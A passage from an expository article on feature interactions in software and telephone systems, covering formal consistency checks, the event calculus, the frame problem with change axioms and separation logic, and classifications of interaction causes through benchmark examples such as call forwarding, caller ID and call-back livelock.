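The temperature control adds the premise F → M, so the descriptions now give two causes of movement. The convention now supplies only the weaker statement M → (B ∨ F), meaning that if something is moving, it is a burglar or the fan. On a hot day with no burglar, the fan turns, the sensor detects it and the system calls the police. This is consistent with every premise, so R1 no longer follows, although nobody withdrew anything. The example meets all three conditions of the definition: each feature works alone, the two don't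 work together, and removing either leaves one that works.

The version with the default fits the explanation by unstated assumptions better than the contradiction does. In the contradiction, somebody had written down that only burglars move in the room, and a colleague could have read it and objected. With the default, the proof still relies on that assumption, but no document states it.

The tests and informal arguments that Classen and colleagues accept as proofs are especially likely to contain such defaults. If a technician tests the alarm in a room without a fan, the result supports R1 only for rooms like that one. The test report probably won't mention that there was no fan, because nothing about the test would make the technician think of it.

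Both ways of finding the interaction depend on the premise F → M, which the temperature control's engineers don't need. They can prove R2 from S2 and F → C alone. If they write down only what their proof needs, W2 will omit the fact that the blades move. The combined premises are then consistent even on a hot day with no burglar, because nothing in them connects the fan with movement. The default also still supplies M → B, so the joint proof succeeds and the software reports no interaction, even though the police still come. A formal check can find this failure only if someone records a side effect that is irrelevant to the feature that causes it.

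In their experiments, Classen and colleagues found that several descriptions, mostly domain assumptions, were common to all the features, and they planned to put these in a shared base that every proof would include. This base would be a sensible place for facts about the room that belong to neither feature in particular, such as that the sensor registers a turning fan as movement.

Calder and colleagues identify non-monotonicity as a common difficulty for formal methods in this field, because a new feature nearly always requires a change to the original service. They credit Hugo Velthuijsen with first describing the problem and suggesting non-monotonic logics as a solution. Most researchers nevertheless kept using monotonic logics and devised special techniques to get round the difficulty. In one notable technique, Hall divided each description into foreground and background behaviour. This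 let Hall add features that disturb the basic service, and dismiss many apparent interactions as clashes between the background of one feature and the foreground of another.

### Six checks and a prototype

Since a contradiction would let the main proof succeed trivially, Classen and colleagues surround it with five consistency checks. They apply all six to each feature and then to each product:

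| Check | Fault it excludes |
|---|---|
| S \|≁ false | the specification contradicts itself |
| W \|≁ false | the domain assumptions contradict one another |
| R \|≁ false | the requirements contradict one another |
| S, W \|≁ false | the specification contradicts the assumptions |
| W, R \|≁ false | no system could meet the requirements in this environment |
| S, W \|∼ R | the requirements do not follow |

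The classical version of the fan and alarm passes all six checks, because a cool day with no burglar satisfies every statement in both columns. It fails the fourth check only if the premises include a hot day with no burglar. The version with the silent default fails the last check without that premise. The six checks can therefore detect an interaction in a non-monotonic formalism that they would miss in classical logic.

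For their prototype, Classen and colleagues chose the event calculus, a logical language for describing events and their effects over time. *Using the Event Calculus to Reason about Problem Diagrams* (Classen, Laney and colleagues, 2008) explains how to write requirements, assumptions and specifications in it. A fluent is a property that can change over time, such as whether something is moving. The main predicates are Happens(e, t), meaning that event e occurs at time t; HoldsAt(f, t), meaning that fluent f is true at time t; and Initiates(e, f, t) and Terminates(e, f, t), meaning that event e at time t makes fluent f true or false, respectively, from the next moment.

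Fluents normally obey a "law of inertia", under which they change only when an event changes them. Such a law serves the same purpose as frame axioms, which state that an action leaves some part of the world unchanged. Programs that use the event calculus usually add the convention that events have only the effects described, which makes the reasoning non-monotonic.

In this notation, an engineer could write the relevant parts of the fan and alarm as follows, leaving out the sensor for brevity:

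- W1: Initiates(BreakIn, Burglar, t) and Initiates(BreakIn, Movement, t)
- S1: Happens(CallPolice, t) ↔ HoldsAt(Movement, t)
- R1: Happens(CallPolice, t) ↔ HoldsAt(Burglar, t)
- S2: HoldsAt(Hot, t) → Happens(StartFan, t)
- W2: Initiates(StartFan, Movement, t) and Terminates(StartFan, Hot, t)

Suppose at time 0 the room is hot and empty, with nothing moving, and nobody ever breaks in. In the alarm's description alone, only a break-in can start movement, so nothing moves and the system makes no call. When the engineer adds the temperature control, the fan starts at time 0, so at time 1 Movement holds and the system calls the police. Burglar is still false, because no event has made it true, so R1 fails.

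The prototype, an Eclipse plug-in called FIFramework, automates this kind of search. The user writes the formulas for each feature in a file, and the plug-in gathers the ones it needs for a given check. It passes them to Decreasoner, an event-calculus program by Erik Mueller, which translates them into a satisfiability problem, a large formula of true-or-false variables. A standard SAT solver then looks for values that make the whole formula true. If it finds some, Decreasoner converts them back into a readable timeline of events and fluents.

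This tool found the two conflicts in the 11-feature smart home. Classen and colleagues say it needs to scale better before they try it on a realistic case.

Classen's 2007 paper takes the example of a fan setting off a false alarm from 2003 work by Kolberg, Magill and Wilson, so the interaction was known before anyone wrote the formulas. People who know that a fan can set off an alarm will naturally write down that a fan causes movement. The prototype shows that a computer can find the conflict once that fact is in the description, but it gives little evidence that engineers who had never heard of the problem would have included it.

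The event calculus also limits what the tool can check. Decreasoner works only with a finite stretch of time, chosen by the analyst, so it could miss an interaction that takes longer to develop. Classen, Laney and colleagues add that event-calculus descriptions generally do not distinguish a system's inputs from its outputs. Engineers therefore cannot verify that the system accepts every possible input, which they must do to check relative consistency.

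### The cost of checking every product

Checking each feature alone is fairly cheap, because the work grows in proportion to the number of features. The expense comes from the combinations. Classen and colleagues generate every product that the catalogue allows and run the checks on each, at a cost of

O(2ⁿ + N · Γ(n))

where n is the number of features, N is the number of valid products and Γ(n) is the cost of checking one product. The O means that the formula gives the rate of growth and not an exact running time. The 2ⁿ comes from generating the products, since n features have 2ⁿ possible combinations.

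If customers can choose features freely, N is nearly 2ⁿ. The five functions of the simplified smart home give 31 products, 16 independent features give 65,535, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Rules about which features exclude or require one another reduce the number, but engineers often need the check results to know which rules to write.

When a product fails, someone still has to find the smallest set of features responsible. This minimality condition makes the result much easier for an engineer to use, but the procedure for finding the set can require a joint proof for every subset, with complexity O(2ⁿ · Γ(n)). The procedure is also the only one of the four in the paper that the prototype does not automate.

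Detecting interactions can still take a lot of computation when the logic is classical. Areces and colleagues proved that detecting interactions in their telephone language takes at most exponential time. In their early experiments, the time for a consistency check grew exponentially with the number of subscribers, even for the basic service with no features added. In *Model Checking Lots of Systems*, Classen, Heymans and colleagues later used one model of a whole product family to verify its members efficiently, without repeating the work that the products have in common.

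## The frame problem and the clause "nothing else changes"

The smart home alarm met its requirement only while readers of the descriptions assumed that nothing in the room moves unless a description gives a cause. Artificial intelligence researchers had needed such conventions since the 1960s, because describing what an action leaves unchanged takes a surprising amount of work. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named this difficulty the frame problem in 1969.

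McCarthy and Hayes came across the frame problem in an example about a telephone call. They wanted to prove that a person who looks up someone's number in the telephone book and then dials it will end up in conversation with them. Their premises covered the caller's telephone and book, the listing, the other person being at home, and the effects of looking up and dialling a number. The proof failed because nothing in the premises implied that the caller still has the telephone after looking up the number, or that the other person is still at home by then. McCarthy and Hayes had to add these facts as extra premises, which they called ad hoc.

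Each of these additions is a frame axiom. With n actions and m properties, there are m × n pairs of an action and a property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains that nearly all of these pairs need a frame axiom, because most actions do not affect most properties.

### Enrolling in a course

Alex Borgida, John Mylopoulos and Raymond Reiter showed in 1995 that people who specify software have the same problem. Engineers commonly specify a procedure by a precondition, which must be true before it runs, and a postcondition, which must be true afterwards. A simplified version of their example, a university system in which students enrol in courses, shows the difficulty.

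The system stores a set called Enrolled, which contains a pair (s, c) for each student s who takes course c. It also stores size(c), the number of students in the course, and limit(c), the largest number allowed. A prime marks a value after the procedure has run. The procedure enrol(s, c) then has this specification:

- Precondition: (s, c) ∉ Enrolled and size(c) < limit(c)
- Postcondition: (s, c) ∈ Enrolled′ and size′(c) = size(c) + 1

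On a loose reading, any outcome that makes the postcondition true is acceptable. A program that enrols Ann in biology, removes Bob from chemistry and sets every course limit to zero would meet the specification.

Hardly anyone would read it that way. People add "and nothing else changes" without noticing, and this tight reading is the one the university wants. To write it in ordinary logic, an engineer needs frame axioms such as these:

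- For every other pair (t, d), (t, d) ∈ Enrolled′ exactly when (t, d) ∈ Enrolled.
- For every other course d, size′(d) = size(d).
- For every course d, including c, limit′(d) = limit(d).

Grades, fees, room bookings and everything else the system stores each need an axiom as well. A system with 20 procedures and 50 state elements has 1,000 pairs of procedure and element. If each procedure alters two elements, 960 of those pairs need an axiom stating that the procedure leaves the element unchanged. Adding a fifty-first element means revising 20 finished specifications.

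*The frame problem in object-oriented specifications* (Borgida, 1992) had already collected examples of frame axioms causing problems, especially when one class inherits its specification from another. If the specification of a general procedure forbids any change it doesn't list, a specialised version that must also update a new field contradicts the specification it inherits.

### Switching courses

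A computer could generate the 960 axioms, so their number is mostly a nuisance. Tight specifications can also contradict each other, which matters more to anyone who combines components.

Suppose that the university wants a procedure for switching, in which student s leaves course a and joins course b. The obvious way to specify it is to require the postconditions of drop(s, a) and enrol(s, b) together. On the tight reading, their effects on Enrolled are:

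- drop(s, a): Enrolled′ = Enrolled − {(s, a)}
- enrol(s, b): Enrolled′ = Enrolled ∪ {(s, b)}

Ann takes logic and wants to take biology instead. The first line requires the set to lose Ann's place in logic and otherwise stay the same, so she is not in biology. The second requires it to gain her place in biology and otherwise stay the same, so she is still in logic. No program can satisfy both lines. Worse, a theorem prover given both can prove any requirement from them, as with the hospital monitor that does nothing.

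Neither engineer made a mistake about the university. The clause "nothing else changes" is true of each procedure when it runs alone, but not when both run in the same step.

Running the procedures one after the other avoids the contradiction, because enrol then starts from the set that drop has produced. But Ann briefly has no place in either course, and if biology fills up during that time, she loses both. Some components cannot run one after the other. An alarm, for example, has to keep monitoring while the fan turns. Classen and colleagues define interaction by asserting all the features' statements together, so tight specifications can contradict each other even if the features themselves would work well together.

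Leaving the clause out removes the contradiction. The loose postconditions require only that Ann is out of logic and in biology. The engineer then loses the ability to prove invariants, which are statements that must stay true whatever the system does. One that the university surely wants is that no course exceeds its limit:

size(d) ≤ limit(d) for every course d

To show that enrol(s, c) preserves the invariant, an engineer would start with the precondition, size(c) < limit(c). Then size(c) + 1 ≤ limit(c), so size′(c) ≤ limit(c). But the invariant requires size′(c) ≤ limit′(c), and the loose specification does not connect limit′(c) with limit(c). For all the other courses, it doesn't constrain size′ or limit′ at all. Any sensible program would preserve the invariant, but nobody can prove that from the specification.

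Calder and colleagues describe a similar tension in telephony. Feature descriptions that omit too much run into the frame problem, while those with too much implementation detail can lead to false reports of interactions.

### Change axioms

Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter's remedy is to organise the clause by state element instead of by procedure. For each element, a change axiom lists the procedures that may alter it:

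- If (s, c) ∉ Enrolled and (s, c) ∈ Enrolled′, then enrol(s, c) ran.
- If (s, c) ∈ Enrolled and (s, c) ∉ Enrolled′, then drop(s, c) ran.
- If size′(c) ≠ size(c), then enrol or drop ran for course c.
- If limit′(c) ≠ limit(c), then setLimit(c) ran.

The procedures keep their loose postconditions. The number of axioms now grows with m rather than m × n, and switching courses works. If a switch counts as a drop and an enrolment in the same step, Ann moves from logic to biology, and Bob keeps his place in chemistry because nobody ran drop for him. The engineer can also prove the invariant, since setLimit did not run.

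The idea came from artificial intelligence, where such statements are called "explanation closure" axioms. In an example from Lifschitz's *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, if someone was outside a room before and is inside it afterwards, the only possible explanation is that this person entered.

The alarm depended on an axiom of this kind, "Nothing but a burglar moves in the room." This axiom allows a burglar as the only explanation for movement, so it is false because the fan also moves.

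A change axiom is true only if its author knows every procedure that can alter the element. Suppose the university adds cancel(c), which removes all the students from a course. Students can now leave a course without dropping it, so the second axiom above is false. If nobody edits it, the combined description implies that every student in a cancelled course dropped it, and a university that charges a fee for dropping late could wrongly charge them. Someone has to notice the error and change the axiom's ending to "then drop(s, c) or cancel(c) ran".

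Areces and colleagues had to make a correction of this sort. In their description of a telephone network, they list the actions that can end each state of a phone and specify that all other actions leave that state unchanged. For example, an idle phone stops being idle only if its owner lifts the receiver or someone dials its number. They needed these statements to find the clash between call forwarding and call blocking, because the proof requires another phone that was idle at the start to remain idle after user A lifts the receiver on A's own phone.

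Forwarding made the lists wrong. When B forwards calls to C, dialling B's number no longer affects B's phone, and it makes C's phone ring, which the original list for C rules out. Without an edit to the lists, forwarding would contradict the basic service even with no blocking involved. Areces and colleagues call the edit straightforward, which is true for people who wrote the whole description.

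Writing change axioms is harder when nobody owns the whole description, as with WordPress plugins by developers who have never heard of each other. A related demand is that engineers formally state how all of a system's features interact before they verify it. Zave, quoted in Atlee's *Feature Interactions* (2011), calls this "exactly the chore that feature-orientation was meant to avoid". Change axioms require less, since they list which components can alter an element and not what should happen when two of them do, but somebody still has to maintain the list.

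### Letting the logic fill in the rest

The list can also come from a default. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the "common sense law of inertia", a rule of thumb that an action does not change a property unless there is evidence that it does. Reiter proposed a precise version in 1980, which Lifschitz calls the frame default. Under this rule, something that has a property before an action still has it afterwards if it is consistent to assume so.

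In Lifschitz's example, Alice is in a room and Bob is outside, and then Bob enters. Nothing contradicts the assumption that Alice is still in the room, so it holds by default. The corresponding default, that people outside stay outside, does not apply to Bob because it would contradict the effect of his entering.

This also handles the switch from logic to biology. The engineer combines the two loose postconditions, and the default preserves every place in a course that neither of them changes. In effect, the default sets the meaning of "else" after the procedures are combined, whereas the tight specifications set it for each procedure beforehand.

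It proved hard to find a default that gives the right answers. A few years after Reiter proposed his, McCarthy proposed preferring accounts of events in which as little as possible departs from normal persistence. Two researchers at Yale answered with a story about a man called Fred, who is alive at the start. Someone loads a gun, waits and shoots at Fred, and one would expect Fred to die. In another account, the gun mysteriously becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred survives. Only the first account includes Fred's death and only the second includes the unloading, so neither has fewer changes in McCarthy's sense and his rule cannot choose between them.

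According to Lifschitz, this example made researchers doubt default theories in general, although it did not test Reiter's frame default. By 1987, seven years after Reiter proposed it, nobody had used the frame default to describe any specific domain. It later turned out to work well, and programs called answer set solvers can now automate part of the reasoning. Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński also consider a rule of persistence an important part of the solution, but not nearly enough by itself.

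Nor can a default supply an effect that nobody wrote down, such as the movement of the fan's blades.

### Features that take behaviour away

Hugo Velthuijsen brought this discussion to telephony in 1995, in a paper on why new features are often non-monotonic, meaning that they make false something that was true of the system before. Atlee, citing Velthuijsen, gives two examples. A freephone service changes who pays for a call, and call screening blocks some calls that would otherwise have gone through.

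Bredereke points out that call forwarding both restricts the basic service and adds to it, since it prevents calls to the original destination and creates calls to another one. Bredereke concludes that refinement is the wrong way to describe adding such a feature. In refinement, engineers develop a system in steps, and each new version may do only what the previous version allowed, so whatever they proved about the earlier version remains true. Forwarding breaks this rule because, when B forwards calls to C, C's phone rings when A dials B. It is not a pure addition either, because B's phone no longer rings.

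Areces and colleagues, for example, gave the basic service two rules for dialling: an idle phone rings, and a busy phone gives the caller a busy tone. To add forwarding, they replaced these with four rules. Two keep the old behaviour for subscribers who do not forward their calls. The other two cover subscribers who do, one for when the phone at the new destination is idle and one for when it is not.

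They then noticed that their four rules contained a policy nobody had chosen. A call that B forwards to C stops at C, even if C forwards calls to someone else. To allow longer chains, they had to add a new internal network state, which made endless loops possible.

Adding premises in ordinary logic never removes a conclusion, so an engineer who adds forwarding has to rewrite the old premises or choose a way of combining features that overrides them. Thomas (1997), in *Modelling and Analysing User Views of Telecommunications Services*, complains that researchers usually leave this combination operator undefined, which casts doubt on the value of using a formal notation. Some features have to override others or the network. In the paper's example, a caller cannot end an emergency call by hanging up.

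Thomas instead built an explicit model in which each telephone user is a process that moves from state to state. Each feature provides possible next steps, and an order of precedence among the features determines which step applies. Thomas says that an explicit model avoids the frame problem, which is "particularly acute in distributed systems". Each step in the model produces a definite next state, so frame axioms are unnecessary. However, the designer of a new feature has to consider every combination of states and active features that a call could reach.

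Features of this kind also tend to break invariants. Atlee quotes Zave as saying in 2001 that she could not think of one interesting assertion that would be true of a system with all the features of the public telephone network. If Zave is right, proving invariants about such a network is difficult both because specifications omit frame axioms and because most of the invariants one would like to prove are false.

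### What a component changes and what it depends on

"Nothing else changes" can refer to the assumption that a component alters nothing beyond its stated effects, or to the assumption that no other component alters what this one depends on.

Suppose biology has 29 students and a limit of 30, and two students apply at the same moment. Each run of enrol reads 29, finds a free place, adds a student and records the new size as 30. The course now has 31 students. Neither run altered anything it should have left alone, so the assumption about the component was true of both. The course exceeded its limit because each run also depended on nobody else enrolling between its check and its update.

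Frame axioms cover only what the component itself does. "Enrol does not alter the limits" does not imply "the limits stay the same while enrol runs", because another component could change them. Preconditions and postconditions describe a procedure as if it ran in a single step with nothing else running, and under that assumption there is no need to write down the second statement. This simplification is reasonable for a program with one user, but not for features that are always active.

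In Zave and Jackson's terms, a promise about the component's own effects belongs in the specification S, and a premise about other components belongs among the domain assumptions W. The builders can check the promise by examining what they have built, but they cannot check the premise this way because it also covers components that other people may add years later. Rely-guarantee conditions, a kind of contract for programs that run at the same time, state the promise and the premise separately.

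The calling card behaved as described, since its description specified that "#" ends the call. The failure came from the voice-mail service's false premise that the call would continue. In the fan example, the diagnosis depends on what the engineers wrote. If their description of the temperature control does not mention that the blades move, the component changes something beyond its stated effects. If the description does mention it, the description is accurate and only the alarm's premise is false.

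If every component came with a complete list of what it alters and what it depends on, an engineer could compare the lists. If one component depends on nothing that another alters, the premise that nothing else changes is true as far as those two are concerned. The comparison would still miss changes that no component makes, such as a cat walking through the living room.

### Unlisted preconditions and indirect effects

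Two related problems make such lists hard to complete. The first, the qualification problem, is that an action usually has more preconditions than anyone can list. Turning the key starts a car only if there is fuel in the tank, the battery works and, in a well-known example, nobody has put a potato in the exhaust pipe. Enrolling a student requires a free place, but the database must also be accepting changes, and the university must not have expelled the student that morning.

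A new component often adds a precondition to an old action. Before call blocking existed, dialling an idle phone was enough to make it ring. The engineers who wrote that rule could not have made an exception for blocked callers, because no lists of blocked numbers existed.

The ramification problem is that actions have indirect effects. Suppose the university defines size(c) as the number of students in course c, so no procedure needs to update it. An engineer who writes "enrol changes Enrolled and nothing else" contradicts that definition, because Enrolled gains a student while size(c) stays the same. To write correct frame axioms, one must already know the indirect effects. A common remedy is to apply inertia only to the elements that procedures alter directly, and to calculate everything else from them. This works as long as someone has written down those dependencies.

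In the smart home, the temperature control only switches on a motor directly. As a result, the fan blades turn, the air cools, the sensor sends a signal and the police get a call. The last two effects depend on a component that the temperature team may never have seen. The team has a ramification problem because it missed an effect of its own device. For the alarm's designers, the same fan is a qualification problem, because they treated movement as a sign of a burglar without listing the condition that no fan is turning.

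### Declaring what a component may touch

Borgida divides the proposed remedies into notational conventions that let engineers abbreviate frame axioms and approaches that make "nothing else changes" part of the specification language's meaning.

Many specification languages now offer a modifies clause, in which a procedure lists the state it may change. A verifier can check the code against this list to enforce the promise that the component changes nothing else. The list has to be complete, including any state changed by other procedures that this procedure calls.

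The results depend on how finely the engineer divides the state. If enrol and drop both declare "modifies Enrolled", their specifications no longer contradict each other when the university combines them into a switch. However, the clause now permits any change to the set, so Bob's place in chemistry is unprotected again. If enrol instead declares that it modifies only the pair (s, b), and drop only the pair (s, a), Bob's place is protected but the contradiction returns.

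Separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000 for programs that work directly on computer memory, takes a different approach. The notation {P} C {Q} means that if P is true when program C starts, C runs without a memory error, and Q is true if and when it finishes. The formula P ∗ R means that the memory divides into two parts that do not overlap, with P true of one and R true of the other. The frame rule is:

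from {P} C {Q}, conclude {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}

The rule is valid because {P} C {Q} counts as true only if C touches no existing memory outside the part that P describes. So R can be any statement about the rest of the memory, as long as C doesn't assign to any variable that R mentions, and it remains true without frame axioms. The engineer has to declare everything that the program touches, including memory that it only reads.

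A companion rule covers two programs that run at the same time on separate parts of the memory:

from {P₁} C₁ {Q₁} and {P₂} C₂ {Q₂}, conclude {P₁ ∗ P₂} C₁ ∥ C₂ {Q₁ ∗ Q₂}

Suppose the university stores a separate list of students for each course. Dropping logic touches only the logic list, and enrolling in biology touches only the biology list. Engineers can then use the rule for parallel programs to prove the result the university wants, that Ann ends up off the logic list and on the biology list, and the frame rule to prove that the chemistry list is unchanged. If both procedures also update Ann's fee account, they no longer use separate parts of memory, so the rule for parallel programs does not apply. The engineers then have to specify how the procedures share the account.

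Declarations like these would have exposed the conflict over the "#" key, since both services would have had to list the caller's keypad. The fan is a harder case because no program can check a living room for undeclared effects, so the temperature team would have to think of declaring "movement in the room" themselves. A verification program can detect when code touches a memory location the engineer did not declare, because a computer's memory consists of numbered locations.

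## Does every interaction come from an unstated assumption?

According to the strong version of the thesis, unwanted interactions have only one cause. Engineers who sort interactions by cause usually find several. A widely used collection of examples comes from Cameron, Griffeth and colleagues (1993), in *A feature-interaction benchmark for IN and beyond*. "IN" stands for Intelligent Network, the telephone industry's standard scheme for adding features to switches. The benchmark has 22 examples and, as Bredereke summarises it, three families of causes:

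| Family | Kinds of cause |
|---|---|
| Violated feature assumptions | naming, availability of data, which company administers what, control of the call, signalling protocol |
| Limits of network support | telephones that can send few signals, network components that can exchange little information |
| Problems intrinsic to distributed systems | competition for resources, features that each customer sets up differently, timing and races, features spread over several machines, operations that other events can interrupt |

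Zave lists eight common causes, and only one of them mentions assumptions: features rely on assumptions about technology, and technology changes. The other seven are:

- One feature makes an exception to a more general one.
- The people on a call have conflicting goals and use their features to pursue them.
- Several features treat the same condition.
- One feature fills a role that another feature refers to.
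- Engineers use a two-party protocol for more than two parties.
- Features compete for a shared resource, such as the voice channel to a user.
- One signal has several meanings.

Some of these causes still involve assumptions. The Intelligent Network's description of a basic call has exactly one receiving end, and many features take that for granted. Bredereke gives the example of a building block that checks one dialled number against a list of forbidden numbers, although call forwarding can change the number several times before the call connects. This fits Zave's entry on two-party protocols, and it also involves the false assumption that a call has only one destination.

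Interactions that arise from network limits can also involve an assumption. Bredereke, in *On Preventing Telephony Feature Interactions which are Shared-Control Mode Confusions*, quotes a benchmark example about hotels where outside companies bill guests for their calls. These companies cannot find out from the network whether a call was answered, so some of them charge for every call that lasts longer than a fixed time. A guest may then pay for an unanswered call that rang for a long time, while a short conversation is free. The missing information is a limit of the network, but the billing goes wrong because it relies on the assumption that only answered calls last that long.

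The same paper adds user confusion, a cause on neither list. In 8 of the 22 examples, Bredereke found a total of 12 cases where a telephone was not in the state its user believed it was in. In a variant of one example, a caller's friend suddenly needs help, so the caller puts the friend on hold and consults the 911 operator. The caller then wants to ask the friend something but cannot switch back, because the 911 feature doesn't let anyone put the operator on hold. A three-way call would have worked, but the caller had to know that in advance. In Zave and Jackson's framework, what callers know about their telephones is part of the environment, so such confusion can also count as a false assumption.

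The lists mostly describe how a failure happens, while the thesis describes what the engineers left out. Both descriptions can be true of one failure, so the lists alone don't refute the strong version. Conflicting goals are harder to explain as unstated assumptions. Mario Kolberg and Evan Magill checked the benchmark against TINA, a newer network architecture that distinguishes users from their telephones. Bredereke reports in *Feature Orientation Considered Harmful?* that several of the interactions were still possible, and attributes them to violated assumptions or conflicting goals.

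### Three questions

To separate these two causes, one can ask three questions about an interaction:

1. When the features run together, does anyone's requirement go unmet? If not, the interaction is harmless or intended.
2. Could any system satisfy all the requirements in this environment? If not, the cause is a goal conflict.
3. If some system could, which premise was missing, and would writing it down have exposed the clash?

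Robinson, Pawlowski and Volkov, in *Requirements Interaction Management*, give a formal version of question 2. With I for an implemented system and W for the domain assumptions, two requirements conflict if:

- there is a system I₁ such that I₁, W ⊢ R₁
- there is a system I₂ such that I₂, W ⊢ R₂
- there is no system I₃ such that I₃, W ⊢ R₁ ∧ R₂

Each system also has to be consistent with W.

The answer depends on which signals a system can detect. On many telephones, pressing the hook switch briefly can mean either "add a third person to this call" or "accept the call that is waiting". If a new call arrives just before the user presses the switch to add someone, the user hasn't yet heard the tone that announces it, and the network can't determine from the signal which meaning the user intends. No system can reliably do what the user wants with that telephone, but a system could if the telephone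 had a separate button for each function. Robinson and colleagues note that whether a conflict exists can depend on what analysts include in their description of the environment.

### The unlisted number

Caller-number delivery shows the caller's number to the person receiving the call, but a subscriber with an unlisted number pays for the network not to reveal it. When this subscriber calls someone who has caller-number delivery, the two features require the network to both show and hide the number. No system could do both, so this is a goal conflict, and Bredereke also classifies it as one. The remedy is to weaken one of the features, for instance by displaying 1-111-1111-1111 for every unlisted caller.

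Better documentation would have revealed this conflict earlier but could not have removed it, because the two customers want incompatible things. Somebody has to decide which customer gets less than they asked for.

Zave describes another loss of privacy that has a different cause. Bob corresponds with Alice through a remailer, a service that gives him an anonymous address and forwards her messages to his real one. He then goes on holiday and turns on an automatic reply. When Alice writes to him, the reply comes from his real address, and she learns who he is. A system could keep Bob anonymous and still send the automatic reply by routing it back through the remailer. The automatic reply relied on the assumption that anyone whose message reaches an address already knows that address. An engineer who saw this assumption in writing could have objected that people forward mail.

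### Requirements that conflict only sometimes

Caller-number delivery and the unlisted number get on perfectly well until a particular pair of people talk. Van Lamsweerde, Darimont and Letier (1998), in *Managing conflicts in goal-driven requirements engineering*, define the main types of inconsistency that arise between requirements. As Robinson and colleagues report their definitions, requirements are in "conflict" if they contradict one another outright, given the domain assumptions. They "diverge" if there is a boundary condition B such that:

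- the requirements contradict one another when B is true
- removing any one requirement removes the contradiction
- B can actually happen

A goal conflict, in the sense of question 2, can be of either type.

Their example is a library. A borrower wants to keep a book for as long as she needs it, while the staff want every book back within d days. Both get what they want if everyone finishes in time. Van Lamsweerde and colleagues find the boundary condition by working backwards:

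1. Negate the staff's requirement: somebody has a book and keeps it for more than d days.
2. Use the borrower's requirement, that someone who has a book and still needs it keeps it.
3. Replace "keeps it" in step 1 with the condition that leads to it in step 2: somebody has a book and needs it for more than d days.

The result is B. Van Lamsweerde and colleagues also offer rules of thumb for finding such cases without a derivation. One is to look for a divergence wherever one requirement is to provide information about something and another is to keep such information confidential. An engineer using this rule would find the unlisted-number case directly.

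A defender of the strong version could reply that, for every boundary condition B, the unstated assumption is "B never happens". With that assumption added, both requirements can be met, so the divergence seems to be an omission after all.

The reply works when it is an open question whether B can happen. *Structural Similarity of Boundary Conditions and an Efficient Local Search Algorithm* (2021) gives the example of a pump that must be on when the water in a mine is high and off when there is methane. In *ACoRe* (2023), the boundary condition is ◇(h ∧ m), meaning that high water and methane occur together at some time. A mining engineer might have good reason to think that this never happens in a particular mine. That would then be a real assumption about the mine, which someone should write down and check.

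For the unlisted number, the corresponding assumption is that subscribers with unlisted numbers never call anyone who has caller-number delivery. But everyone knows that any subscriber can dial any other. If W includes this fact, the assumption contradicts W and so cannot be used to complete the proof. A defender of the strong version could leave the fact out of W, but then that version would hold only because nobody wrote down something everyone knew. The unlisted number is therefore a counterexample to the strong version.

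### Who is "the caller"?

Bob forwards all his calls to Carol, who uses call screening to block Alice. If Alice calls Bob, should her call reach Carol? In Zave's version of this case, the forwarding feature replaces Alice's address with Bob's because Bob is considered responsible for this part of the call. The screening feature then treats the call as coming from Bob and lets it through.

Whether any system could satisfy both requirements depends on which calls Carol wants to refuse, so the notion of "caller" is crucial, as Bredereke puts it. If she never wants to speak to Alice, and Bob wants everyone who calls him to reach Carol, they have a goal conflict. If Carol only wants to refuse calls that Alice makes to Carol's own number, both can have what they want.

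The premise that a call's source address identifies the caller is also missing. Writing it down would very probably have exposed the clash, because the forwarding feature changes that address. The same premise explains a second failure in Zave's list. If Carol misses the forwarded call and uses a feature that returns it, the feature calls Bob's address, and the network forwards her call back to her.

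Bredereke wrote a formal specification of a telephone system that defines telephone devices, humans and user roles separately. Call screening then becomes two features, one that blocks devices and one that blocks users. Forwarding also becomes two, one for a person who moves to another telephone and one for a person who hands over a role to someone else. All combinations of screening and forwarding then work without adverse interactions. The definitions make clear what each feature offers, but they cannot reconcile Carol's and Bob's wishes if those really are incompatible. A software tool also found a new problem: the two screening features replaced the same part of the specification with contradictory statements, so Bredereke had to specify how they should behave together.

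Au and Atlee (1997), in *Evaluation of a State-Based Model of Feature Interactions*, show what such a premise looks like as a formula. Their case concerns outgoing calls. Alice has a feature that prevents calls from her telephone to a list of forbidden numbers, and it checks each number she dials. She can get round it by forwarding her own telephone to a forbidden number and then calling herself. Put simply, the feature relies on this premise:

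for every x, if Alice has a connection to x, then the feature has checked x

When the forwarded call goes through, Alice is connected to a number that the feature never checked, so the formula is false. A program that tests the formula in every state the system can reach would find the clash.

### Two features that want the same call

An automatic call-back feature helps its subscriber reach a busy number. Zave's version waits until both telephones are idle, rings the subscriber and then calls the other person. If any step fails, it sets a timer and tries again.

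Suppose Alice and Bob both use this feature to reach each other. As soon as both telephones are idle, Alice's feature rings Alice and Bob's feature rings Bob. Each feature then finds the other telephone busy, ends the attempt and sets its timer. Both timers run out at about the same time, and the cycle repeats. This can go on forever, although both telephones are idle between attempts. It is a livelock, in which components keep acting but make no progress. In the benchmark's version, Alice and Bob have to restart their features after each failure, so they can end the cycle by not restarting them.

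A single call between Alice and Bob would satisfy both requirements, so their goals do not conflict. This differs from what Van Lamsweerde and colleagues call competition, where two uses of the same feature have conflicting goals, such as two meetings that both need the only convenient date.

The missing premise is that whatever made the other telephone busy will not keep recurring at the same moments as the attempts. The designers included a timer to try again when the telephone is busy, but trying again helps only if this premise holds. A second copy of the feature with the same timer violates it. An engineer who wrote the premise down would have had a good chance of noticing this, because the other component is the one the engineer had just designed. A random delay before each attempt would make it very unlikely that the two features keep trying at the same moments.

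This failure belongs under timing and races on Cameron and colleagues' list, a category they call "intrinsic" to distributed systems. The category describes the mechanism correctly, but the failure was avoidable, because the random delay would prevent it without making the system any less distributed.

A badly chosen requirement can hide this failure. In *Telephony feature validation against eventuality properties and interaction detection*, du Bousquet and Gaudoin (2005) studied a similar pair of features. They had required that a call-back feature switch itself off when the two people have a connection. Alice and Bob never get a connection, so the system never violates this requirement, and the tests found nothing wrong. A better requirement is that the feature eventually switches itself off after someone activates it. No test can run forever, so they ran random simulations of 100,000 steps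 and compared how long the feature stayed active. The times followed a regular statistical distribution when the feature ran alone, but followed none when one version of the other feature was installed, because of the livelock.

### An interaction that the designers wanted

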